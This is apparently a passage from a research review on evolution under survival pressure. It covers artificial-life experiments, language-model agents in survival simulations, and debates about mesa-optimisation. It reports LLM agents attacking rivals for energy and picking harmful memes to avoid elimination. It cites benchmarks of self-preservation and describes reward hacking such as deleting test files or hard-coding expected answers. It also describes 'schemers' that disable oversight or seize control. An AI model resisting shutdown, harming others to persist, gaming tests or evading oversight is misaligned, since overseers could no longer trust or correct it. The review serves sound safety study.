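Runs under the strict condition stagnated because it allowed little departure from the first creature's colours, and as that creature's descendants settled, they covered the ground in more of the same colours. They did not stagnate for lack of creatures that could meet the condition, since planting success roughly doubled during the runs at all three levels.

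With no condition on reproduction, all ten populations lost the ability to plant. Every creature had offspring whatever it did, so selection did not preserve the skill and copying errors destroyed it. Soros and colleagues call this stagnation and conclude that evolution needs a minimal criterion to keep producing new things. But only creatures that try to plant leave a body on the ground, so the visible world was bound to stop changing once none tried. The creatures' colours still varied widely. The runs are therefore stronger evidence that an unneeded skill disappears than that all change stops.

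A builder can use the same method in a survival-only world by making the intended behaviour a condition for breeding. For example, an agent might have to travel 50 units from its birthplace before it can reproduce. Exceeding the standard brings no extra offspring, so selection does not push agents towards extreme values, which often happens when agents are scored. But unlike agents in Chromaria, those in most worlds compete for food and space, and competition favours whatever behaviour meets the standard with the least energy. If the rule counted total distance instead of distance from the birthplace, an agent could qualify by circling beside its food.

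The standard also has to be within reach at the start. Soros and colleagues began every run with a creature that could already plant, found in a preliminary search. Without such a creature, a builder could start with an easy standard and raise it as the population improves.

### Adding a task for robots that spread by meeting

A builder who wants agents to get better at something, not just meet a minimum standard, can add a task. The best-studied examples use groups of robots and start from mEDEA (minimal Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Algorithm), which Nicolas Bredeche and colleagues designed to work without a score.

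*Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) describes a method in which each robot carries a genome that determines its behaviour. When two robots come close, they exchange mutated copies of their genomes, and each stores the copy it receives. After a fixed lifetime, a robot replaces its genome with a randomly chosen stored copy and keeps running, so survival here refers to genomes rather than robots.

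The program does not score how robots behave, but a genome that makes its robot travel will reach more robots than one that makes it stand still. To spread, a genome needs many opportunities to mate and little risk to the robot carrying it (*Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics*, 2015). A robot that has collected no genomes becomes inactive (*Evolution of a Functionally Diverse Swarm via a Novel Decentralised Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, 2018), so a population whose members rarely meet will shrink.

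These robots evolve to travel and meet, but they do no useful work. Haasdijk and colleagues added a task in MONEE (Multi-Objective and open-Ended Evolution), where robots earn a credit for every puck they drive over. After an active life of about 2,000 steps, a robot stops for 200 steps and becomes an "egg", which receives genomes from passing robots along with the credits those robots have earned. It then ranks the genomes by credits and favours the higher ones when it picks its next controller. The environment affects whether a genome reaches an egg, and the task affects how it ranks against the other genomes there. Because the program ranks the candidates, MONEE is no longer survival-only.

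Haasdijk and colleagues ran 64 simulations of 100 robots with the task, and others in which eggs selected genomes at random. The robots with the task collected far more pucks, yet both groups transferred genomes to eggs at about the same rate, roughly 40 times per 1,000 steps. However, the task did not conflict with survival in this experiment, because searching for pucks also brings robots to eggs.

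The experiment also tested how to keep a population working on two tasks. Pucks came in two colours, and a robot that collected both moved more slowly than one that specialised, so most populations ended up collecting almost only one colour. To prevent this, the eggs gave more weight to credits for whichever colour was scarcer among the genomes they had received. If an egg had received 30 credits for green pucks and 10 for red, each red credit would count about three times as much as a green one. Populations then collected the two colours in roughly equal amounts, unless the pressure to specialise was very strong. Without that pressure, the robots still spent a considerable share of their effort on red pucks when green ones earned 100 times as many credits, so a builder may not have to set the rewards for different tasks very precisely.

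### When the task shortens life

Haasdijk (2015), in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, tested what happens when the task and survival conflict. He made the pucks poisonous, so that each one a robot collected cut its remaining lifetime by a fixed percentage of 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50. A robot that collects a puck every 100 steps lives for about 800 steps instead of 2,000 at 20 per cent, and about 430 at 50 per cent.

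Robots learned to avoid the pucks as the poison became stronger when eggs selected at random, but kept collecting them when eggs selected by pucks collected. These collecting robots gathered fewer pucks in total as the poison increased, partly because they spent less time active. The number they collected per active step hardly changed up to a poison level of 20 per cent and fell appreciably only at 50 per cent. Even then, they collected far more than robots without the task did when the pucks were harmless.

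This surprised Haasdijk, because a shorter-lived robot reaches fewer eggs. One likely reason is that a robot that avoids pucks would reach more eggs but lose at most of those that a collector's genome had also reached. The balance would then depend on how many genomes reach each egg. In the 2014 experiments, a very short communication range weakened selection for collecting pucks, which fits this explanation, but it also weakened selection for travelling.

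An added task can therefore outweigh survival by a wide margin. This is useful if the builder has specified the task well, but otherwise the population may pursue the wrong thing even though doing so shortens its members' lives.

A gentler option is to reward the task with longer life and choose genomes for the eggs, or their equivalent, at random, so that selection still depends only on survival. Haasdijk (2016), in *Increasing Reward in Biased Natural Selection Decreases Task Performance*, found that robots learned to collect pucks when each puck extended their lives. But in every setting he tried, they collected fewer pucks when the extensions were larger. Longer lives gave robots fewer opportunities to spread their genomes, presumably because robots adopt new genomes only when a lifetime ends. Larger rewards also weakened selection when those opportunities did arise. So if a run produces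 too little of the intended behaviour, a larger reward may not produce more of it.

### When the builder defines only death

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, went further by removing the points that normally guide learning in Atari games and standard robot-control problems. They decided only what would kill an agent. The agents are small neural networks in a row of cells. At each time step, an agent has a fixed chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in a neighbouring cell if that cell is empty.

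Every agent in a given world has the same chance of copying itself at each step, so only death rates can differ. The type with the lowest death rate therefore has the highest $b/d$ and the highest $b - d$, which makes the implicit objective to put off death for as long as possible.

In one world, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart and died when the pole fell too far. The first 200 agents lasted about 100 steps on average. After about 300 agents, an agent evolved that never let the pole fall, and its copies soon filled every cell. Evolution must then have stopped, because no agent died and no cell was free for a new copy.

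The games produced less obvious results. In some of them, Schmidgall and Hays added hunger, so an agent also died if it went too long without achieving something.

| Game | What kills the agent | What the agents evolved to do |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | The opponent takes the lead | Score only when necessary and let the clock run down |
| Boxing | The opponent lands one punch | Stand in a corner and punch constantly, which keeps the opponent from attacking |
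| Pong | The opponent scores a point | Keep the ball in play forever |
| Space Invaders | The game ends, whether by defeat or by victory | Leave one alien alive and dodge its shots |
| Pong with hunger | The opponent scores, or the agent goes too long without scoring | Win points without losing any |
| BattleZone with hunger | The agent loses five lives, or goes too long without destroying a tank | Destroy about 100 tanks |

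The BattleZone agents without hunger avoided the enemy and drove around aimlessly, because destroying tanks makes the game harder. Adding hunger led to a median score of 102,000 points, comparable to many of the highest scores Schmidgall and Hays knew of at the time.

Schmidgall and Hays describe such behaviour as emerging "without any notion of reward or objectives". That is true of the individual agents, which receive no signal of how well they are doing. It is harder to accept for the whole system, because in the two versions of Pong, agents won points only when Schmidgall and Hays wrote a rule that killed those that didn't. Hunger works like a minimal criterion that an agent has to keep meeting throughout its life, and in Pong that criterion was winning points, as the game's designers intended.

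The rules did not specify how to do it, however, and the agents found inventive methods. In one problem, a two-jointed arm got energy by touching a target that moved to a new position each time. Schmidgall and Hays expected the arm to reach carefully for each target, but it spun rapidly while folding and unfolding, sweeping through every possible position before its energy ran out. They had wanted economical movement from the beginning, but the rules had not required it. When they made movement use energy, agents evolved slow, precise reaching.

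A definition of death therefore contains only as much of the goal as the builder puts into it. To check how much that is, a builder can ignore the game's intended goal, read only the rules for energy and death, and work out how an agent would live as long as possible. In Space Invaders, the agent would do this by avoiding finishing the game.

These results show what can evolve, but not how often. Schmidgall and Hays report the first solution they obtained for each problem, and say that some environments were hard to solve or did not translate well into rules about life and death. In a task that required a two-legged robot to walk, populations repeatedly improved and then crashed, and some died out. The results became more stable when only 10 per cent of copies mutated and copies could go into any cell.

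### Choosing between stated and unstated objectives

An explicit score can be gamed. When Sims scored creatures on speed, he got towers that fell over. He could see the problem as soon as he watched them, because he had asked for speed and could see that it came from falling. He fixed it by giving each creature time to fall over before he began measuring its speed.

Researchers can't see the problem from the score alone. Some of Krcah's jumping creatures appeared to have improved nearly tenfold, and researchers had to watch them to see that they were toppling over. Lehman and colleagues also describe an evolutionary program for repairing software that scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. Many candidates suddenly received perfect scores while still broken, because one of them had deleted the files. In both cases, though, the researchers had a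 surprising score to investigate and a written statement of what it was supposed to measure.

In a survival-only run, the Pong agents that kept the ball in play forever succeeded completely by the only measure in their world. A builder would recognise the stalling as a failure only by remembering that the point of the game was to win. This is the main argument for stating an objective, even an imperfect one, because the rules still contain an objective when none is stated, but its failures are harder to notice.

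A builder can state an objective without selecting for it. Peterson and colleagues kept measuring how well their robots walked while crowding decided which robots died, so they noticed when walking got worse. Haasdijk and colleagues also counted the pucks collected by robots whose eggs chose at random. Agents gain nothing by exploiting a measure that has no effect on births or deaths, so the builder can use it to spot problems without changing what selection rewards.

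An added task is probably the best choice for a builder who can describe the intended behaviour well and needs a lot of it, provided that somebody regularly watches what the agents do. A minimum standard suits a builder who can describe only what the agents must not lose. If nobody can describe the behaviour in advance, which was Channon's reason for avoiding scores, it makes sense to leave selection to survival and measure as much as possible. But a builder who runs many versions of the world and keeps those with the best measurements is selecting for the measure, and so loses the protection of leaving selection to survival.

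## Testing survival pressure on language-model agents

The agents described so far began with random networks or a few dozen instructions for copying themselves, so they had to evolve or learn any clever behaviour inside the simulation. More recently, researchers have put large language models into worlds with energy, scarcity and death. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To make it an agent, a program describes the situation in words (the prompt), the model outputs an action, and the program carries it out. The agent starts with whatever the model learned from its training text about hunger, theft and killing, so selection in the simulation may not have caused its behaviour there at all.

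### A grid with food, rivals and poison

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a 30-by-30 grid world in the style of Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gains 50 from a meal, and needs 150 to reproduce. It dies when its energy runs out.

The prompt sets no goal, but it is not neutral. Its rules include that agents die without energy and can "attack and kill" others to take theirs. At every step it also includes the agent's age and descendants, a request for its thoughts and feelings, and a space for naming a victim. Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in versions from late 2024 to mid-2025, so newer models may behave differently.

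Masumori and Ikegami studied breeding when energy was plentiful, using one small model, GPT-4o-mini, with sharing and attacking switched off. The population grew exponentially for 200 steps and few agents died. Most agents bred soon after reaching 150 units of energy, while a minority saved more first. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this reflects an intrinsic drive to reproduce. However, the agents' reply form offers only six main actions, including reproduction. An agent with plenty of energy that picked among them at random would breed within about six steps on average, so the study needs to compare the agents' behavior with random choice.

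With all actions available and a cap of 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared energy often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents tried to breed often, shared little and never attacked. Once the GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and their population had reached the cap, they settled in the food patches, whereas the GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. In a separate experiment, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The path was either safe or blocked by poison, and when it was blocked, the prompt warned that an agent stepping on the poison would soon die. The percentages and standard deviations they report are consistent with six trials per model in each condition, so the table gives counts.

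| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, told it was a game | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, poison in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
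| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The paper's summary reports attack rates above 80 per cent "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that rate. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper also classes as larger models, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five of its six trials.

The results don't fit a single survival instinct, which would make the same models kill for energy and refuse the poison. GPT-4o did both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro killed in half its trials and always walked into the poison. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku never killed but usually stayed out of the poison. An agent may also refuse the poison because it expects to die before it can deliver the treasure, rather than to preserve itself. A version in which the agent is certain to reach the treasure and dies only afterwards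 would separate the two motives.

The "game" column shows the trials that added one sentence to the prompt, "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and in one of six with it. Masumori and Ikegami take this to mean that the original attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. It could equally mean that GPT-4o follows the tone of the prompt and attacks less when the scenario is called a game. If the sentence had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would still arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

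### Raising the cost of staying alive

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied how hard it was for agents to survive. The Yerkes-Dodson law, from a 1908 study of mice, is that performance first rises with stress and then falls. Pasichnyk looked for the same curve in cooperation among 16 agents, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a 9-by-9 grid. Agents could gather food and tokens, move, rest, train, trade or attack. The prompt contained no advice on strategy, but its opening line described the setting as "a survival arena".

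Each agent consumed a fixed amount of food per turn, called upkeep. Eight sources each produced 3 units of food per turn, so the world could feed at most $24/u$ agents at an upkeep of $u$.

| Upkeep | Agents the food could support | Trades | Attacks | Alive at the end | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 12 | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
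| 5 | 4.8 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk's explanation for the peak at an upkeep of 5 is that agents mostly gather and move when food is easier to get, and die before they can cooperate when it is harder. Those deaths account for much of the decline above 5. Agents proposed about 18 trades at an upkeep of 2 and about 19 at an upkeep of 7, although they took less than a third as many actions at 7. The number of attacks also fell mainly because fewer agents were left to make them. Attacks made up 12 per cent of actions at an upkeep of 2 and 9.5 per cent at an upkeep of 7.

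The peak comes from one run. Three earlier runs at an upkeep of 2, with the same number of food and token sources but an older version of the program, produced 37, 4 and 0 trades. Those three counts, all at the same upkeep, vary more than the counts across the whole curve.

In another run, Pasichnyk let agents breed. Eight "providers" could propose to eight "choosers", and both had to give up food and tokens. Upkeep was 2 and the game lasted 40 turns. Agents made 17 attempts to breed, produced three offspring, sent eight messages and never attacked. Pasichnyk suggests that agents avoided harming potential mates, and describes breeding as a softer pressure under which all agents survive. But only 12 of the 19 agents were alive at the end, so universal survival cannot explain why none attacked.

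The run also differed from the others in too many ways to attribute the result to competition for mates. The grid was smaller, the program was newer, and agents could spend their tokens on proposals and messages, while agents in the other runs had few things to spend them on besides attacks. Some earlier runs without breeding had only 6 or 10 attacks. Repeating the game several times with and without the option to breed, changing nothing else, would show whether breeding mattered.

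### Strategies that spread by imitation

In both of these worlds, every agent in a run used the same model and the same general instructions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added inheritance by simulating 512 people who each use an AI assistant and sometimes copy the set-up of someone whose assistant earns more.

Each set-up pairs one of three models with one of two attitudes, selfish or collective. For each set-up, the model had written 512 strategies in advance, first in words and then as computer code. The assistants play 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. In the simplest game, each player keeps one unit or puts it into a pool, which the program doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2 units per round, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. But a contributor gets back only half of its own unit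 in a group of 4, and about 3 per cent of it in a group of 64. In another game, half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, players harvest a resource that regrows.

After each generation, user $i$ compares earnings with a random user $j$ and copies that user's set-up with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}$$

where $\pi$ is a user's earnings on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a small difference matters if it persists. If selfish users always earned 0.1 more, the chance of copying them would be 52.5 per cent instead of 50, yet they would grow from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 180 generations. Willis and colleagues ran 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size. They measured welfare from 0 per cent, the lowest total the players could earn, to 100 per cent, the highest.

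| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | 60% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 82% | 57% | 91% | 23% |
| Regrowing resource | 44% | 91% | 81% | 15% |

If copying ignored earnings, selfish users would average about 50 per cent, because random changes favour neither attitude. The results for groups of 64 are far enough from 50 per cent to show that selection affected them. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups. When half the users are collective, one in 16 groups of 4 is entirely collective and does very well, but a group of 64 is almost never entirely collective.

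The program decides which agents get copied by comparing written payoffs, and no agent runs out of energy or dies, so the experiment does not select for survival alone. It also selects only among strategies that existed at the start, so it shows which attitudes spread but cannot produce a new one.

### A learned response and a selected one

The attacks in Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent trials can only be a learned response, meaning something the model already does when a prompt describes a particular situation. They can't be a selected behaviour, which becomes common because agents that inherit it leave more copies. The two agents had 40 units between them, about a quarter of what an offspring requires, so neither killing nor sharing could have led to reproduction.

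Births alone would not have changed this. Suppose half the agents attack because of random variation in the model's replies, and attackers leave two offspring while the others leave one. Attackers then produce two-thirds of the next generation. But if every newborn uses the same model and prompt, half the newborns attack. In Price's equation, the inheritance term of $-1/6$ cancels the selection term of $+1/6$, so the average does not change however long the run lasts.

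Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to training, arguing that models absorb survival reasoning, shaped by human evolution, from people's writing about decisions and resources. Pasichnyk calls the training data a kind of "genetic memory". On either account, any selection behind the behaviour acted on humans long before the simulation began, so a builder cannot learn from these results what survival-only selection would produce. The behaviour could still be harmful, since a model that attacks when it reads about scarcity may do damage wherever it reads about scarcity.

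Experiments can separate the explanations because a model can react to death only if its prompt or memory mentions it, while selection depends on whether the program actually removes agents, whatever is in the prompt.

| Control | Expected if the behaviour is a learned response | Expected if selection produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rules but remove survival words from the prompt | It disappears or changes at once | It evolves anyway |
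| Keep the word "death" but return "dead" agents unharmed, with no memory of it | It continues | It never builds up |
| Let offspring inherit strategies with small changes, and compare with offspring that copy a random agent | Both populations behave alike | It spreads only where offspring inherit from parents |
| Run for many generations | It is present from the first step | It grows over generations |

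Both causes can operate in the same run. For example, the first agents to attack might do so because of a learned response, and selection might then spread or remove whatever instructions encourage attacking.

### Changing what the prompt threatens

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compared agents under little pressure with agents that had to reach a financial target to stay in the market. Each agent chose an internet meme to post about a news event and tried to earn upvotes. Some memes were harmful, for instance because they used slurs or mocked a disability. All ten models chose harmful memes more often when they had to reach the target, by 15 percentage points on average.

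The rise appeared in the first round and did not grow, which matches the prediction in the table for a learned response. Sakib and colleagues report that the rule eliminating failing agents was the main cause and that threatening language mattered less. Removing the threatening language may therefore not be enough, and a prompt with no survival theme would also have to leave out the elimination rule.

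Another test suggests that self-preservation doesn't fully explain the behavior. Three of the models recommended harmful memes 9 points more often, on average, when advising a client than when investing for themselves. They also mentioned the harm more often in their reasoning. A personal stake seems to affect whether a model mentions the harm more than which memes it picks.

Wording can also change results where survival is not the subject. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reworded the instructions for agents that set their own tasks in public-service settings. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, produced a file in 30 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the wording, but under every wording it kept working and never declared itself finished. A model's general behaviour may therefore be more reliable than any percentage measured with one prompt. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*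 (2026), which used a survival-themed voting task, also warns that its results depend on the wordings chosen. Masumori and Ikegami tried "attack" and "attack and eliminate" in place of "attack and kill" and got comparable results, but all three versions keep the threat of death.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested models on 1,000 survival crises and found that most of the models took harmful or risky steps to preserve themselves. None of these agents leaves offspring, so the benchmark measures learned responses, and adding more cases would not change that.

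In a later project, *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) made the threat more real by running six agents on the internet for about twelve weeks. Each call to a language model used up part of an agent's monthly budget, and the researchers treated an agent that exhausted its budget as dead. The agents saved, waited and changed their plans for earning money. But the researchers had removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation, and they present the project as a proof of concept without controls. Running the same agents with those instructions left in would show how much of the behaviour depended on removing them. The project also cannot show selection, because its six agents did not reproduce.

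No one seems to have directly tested the second control in the table yet, a "death" that does no harm, but there has been a direct test of the opposite arrangement, in which agents are removed without ever being told.

### Prompts that inherit and mutate

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same multiplication and subtraction problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. They began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged 1 unit for every token they wrote (a word or part of one) and did not penalise mistakes.

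Agents that went bankrupt disappeared. To replace each one, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt with variations. No agent was told about payments or bankruptcy, and none remembered earlier rounds, so a change over the run could not be a reaction to the threat of elimination. The third condition was a neutral control, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and also chose parents at random.

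| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

These figures are averages of ten runs. In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". Agents with such prompts didn't write out their steps and usually got the answer wrong. Writing out the steps makes this model more accurate, so selection against long answers also selected against correct ones, even though no rule rewarded mistakes. For anyone who wanted an arithmetic service, this is a degenerate strategy like those found in much simpler simulated worlds.

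Accuracy also rose in the control, though not by a statistically significant amount. When the model rewrites a prompt, it may tend to add instructions to work more carefully. That tendency could account for up to half of the improvement in the market with fines. The fall in accuracy in the other market is stronger evidence of selection, because selection had to overcome any such tendency. In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

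The experiment comes closer than the others to survival-only selection. Agents disappear when they go bankrupt, but selection isn't quite survival-only because the program chooses parents by ranking the survivors by profit. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that the design resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. Letting each agent pay for a copy of itself once it had saved enough would remove the ranking.

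The runs were also short. Each run replaced about 18 agents in the market with fines, fewer than the 20 it started with, and about 50 in the market that charged for tokens. When the runs that charged for tokens ended, the average agent was still writing 160 tokens for a payment of 100. It was losing 60 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in about 17 more rounds, so prompts would probably have continued to change.

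*Economy of Minds* (2026) uses a similar scheme, deleting agents whose wealth becomes negative and making new ones from altered versions of wealthy agents' prompts. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents have different moral types, and a whole type can go extinct. Its runs start with only eight agents, so luck alone could easily eliminate a type.

*TerraLingua* (2026) is closer to the worlds in earlier sections. Its agents gather food, steal energy, grow old and breed, and offspring inherit their parent's personality traits with mutations. But every agent reads how much energy and time it has left, so if hostile acts increased while traits stayed the same, agents might be responding to scarcity. If hostile traits became common, selection might have favoured them, or mutation might have drifted that way. Giving newborns the traits of a random agent would help to distinguish these explanations.

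### Language models that copy themselves

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) removed human text almost entirely. His agents are tiny language models with at most about 1.2 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Each learns a single text, a program for building and training another such model. When prompted, the model writes the program out from memory, with any errors acting as mutations, and the simulation runs it to create the offspring.

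In one line of descent, 14 or 15 of every 20 copies were exact, and none of the altered copies worked. Hintze then added more than a thousand characters of comments, which the program copies but never runs. A harmless mistake in a comment passed to all 20 children and then to all 20 children of one of them, so variation was inherited. In later experiments, selection improved such models. A model that reproduces by copying its own file, however, makes perfect copies and so cannot evolve.

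These models were not trained on text about hunger or murder, so learned responses to those subjects cannot explain what evolves. This also means the models cannot show how selection would change a model that was trained on such text.

### An experiment that would combine the controls

To test whether selection makes attacking spread, a researcher could reuse the grid simulation where GPT-4o killed its neighbour and give each agent a written strategy that newborns inherit with small changes. The prompt would mention death in half the runs. Within each half, newborns would inherit from their parent in some runs and from a random agent in others. If attacking spread only when newborns inherited from their parents, whether or not the prompt mentioned death, selection would be responsible.

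The main obstacle is running time. Sixty agents acting for 1,000 steps make 60,000 calls to a model. At the speed Pasichnyk reports, 18 seconds per call with four calls at a time, one run would take 75 hours, and a convincing result needs many runs. Willis and colleagues' method could shorten the runs, because the model writes each strategy once as code and doesn't have to be called again at every step. The word "death" could then influence how the model writes or alters a strategy, but not how an agent acts once it has one.

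## Judging what carries over to trained and deployed AI systems

Companies adjust a neural network until it scores well on a written objective and then release it, rather than letting agents eat, breed and die in a simulated world. People who worry about advanced AI have still drawn on evolution for two arguments, either of which could hold if the other failed. The first is that training might produce systems whose aims differ from the objective, just as evolution selected for reproduction but produced creatures with other aims. The second is that once AI systems are deployed, whatever people keep, copy and fund persists, even if its makers intended something else.

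### Evolution as a picture of training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out a careful version of the training argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system was optimised to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap was designed to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it.

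A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network. The network it finds may also be an optimiser, for instance if it predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser. Programmers write only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever goal inside the network happened to produce high scores during training.

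"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses evolution as an example. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the gene copies an organism passes on itself or helps its relatives pass on. Plants achieve this by following fixed rules, without planning. Humans do plan, but few of them care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. In a simulated world, the mesa-objective therefore corresponds to an evolved drive, and the base objective to what selection rewards.

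Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that this is only an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist. In their other example, an agent earns a point for reaching a door, and every door it meets in training is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so training cannot favour one over the other. In a later maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to either. The inner alignment problem is to close this gap between the written objective and the learned goal. The outer alignment problem is to write an objective that matches what the programmers wanted. Sims failed to do this when he scored his creatures on speed and they evolved into towers that fell over.

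### How training differs from evolution

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks we should drop the comparison with evolution altogether. The "sharp left turn" is a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become capable in many areas at once, as humans did, while the methods that kept them safe stop working.

Pope objects that evolution works on two levels and training does not. Selection changes a species' genes slightly in each generation. Within a generation, each animal learns from scratch, and its learning disappears when it dies. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection takes a single step. If culture then lets people pass on one ten-thousandth of what they learn, Pope estimates that it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. On this account, humans leapt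 ahead because culture let them pass on learning, nearly all of which had previously been lost.

Developers do not face this bottleneck. Their usual method, gradient descent, calculates how each of a network's parameters affects its error and adjusts them all to reduce that error. It changes the same network that will later act, and the changes persist.

Pope applies the same reasoning to goals. Each person learns from scratch from the rewards of the world they grow up in, so ancestral and modern humans are the products of different training runs. Comparing them cannot show how one trained system would behave in a new setting. To repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times the optimisation power of the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

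In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this standard of evidence would rule out almost every argument from a comparable case, because the mechanism always differs somewhere. Pope had compared evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, arguing that other car makers can learn nothing from it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post defends that example as a case where two situations look alike but have different causes.

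Pope has the stronger argument about how fast capabilities might jump, because he explains the human leap by a waste of learning that training avoids. His objection applies less to goals, since the agent in the red-door maze can still end up with the wrong goal without an inner learner, a billionfold imbalance or a second training run. The rest of the training argument relies on examples of that kind and hardly needs evolution.

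Pope's distinction also affects which simulated worlds are informative. Kanagawa and Doya's agents inherited a reward and learned everything else from scratch, so they share evolution's two levels, and their taste for poison is weak evidence about trained networks. Pichler and Cañamero's drifters did not learn, so selection acted directly on the network that steered them, which is closer to what gradient descent does. But gradient descent doesn't depend on lucky mutations. If the reward penalizes a harm, and training includes situations where that harm occurs, every bad outcome weakens the behaviour that led to it.

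Three of the training argument's conditions hold for any network trained this way, if we read them loosely:

- **Variation.** More than one internal goal can earn the same reward, as in the maze. There is usually only one network, so the rivals are patterns inside it and not separate individuals.
- **Inheritance.** Each update starts from the parameters that the previous one left.
- **Differential copying.** Updates strengthen whatever led to reward. Nothing is literally copied.

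The argument also requires that the network has a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and that it meets situations where that goal and the reward favour different actions. Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers as very poorly understood. Deployed systems do meet unfamiliar situations, so the first requirement is more doubtful than the second.

### Motives that earn the same reward

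Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025 to work out which motives a selection process would favour, and one of them explains it further in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The model traces what happens to "cognitive patterns", the tendencies inside a system that drive its behaviour. It maps what a pattern's actions lead to during training, such as a high reward, and whether those results give the pattern influence in deployment. The patterns most likely to end up in the released system are those whose actions do most to get them selected.

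Three very different kinds of pattern do well by this test.

| Class | What it aims for | What it might do in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake | Find new ways to get reward, including ways that never came up in training |
| Schemers | Some long-term goal, for which influence is useful | Disable oversight, shape later models, or eventually take control |
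| Kludges | A bundle of stand-ins that happened to earn reward | Repeat familiar tricks, with little skill at unprecedented ones |

Suppose a model in training has to write a program that passes certain tests, and it can pass them by copying the expected answers into the code. A developer would see the same cheating from a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge, though their motives differ. The fitness-seeker cheats because it wants the reward, the schemer because a high reward keeps it from being changed before release, and the kludge because it has come to favour copying test answers.

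A short calculation, which is not part of the post, makes clear what then decides between them. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the chances that training would arrive at motives $A$ and $B$ if reward played no part, and let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be how strongly reward favours each. The odds after selection are

$$\frac{P_A}{P_B} \times \frac{S_A}{S_B}$$

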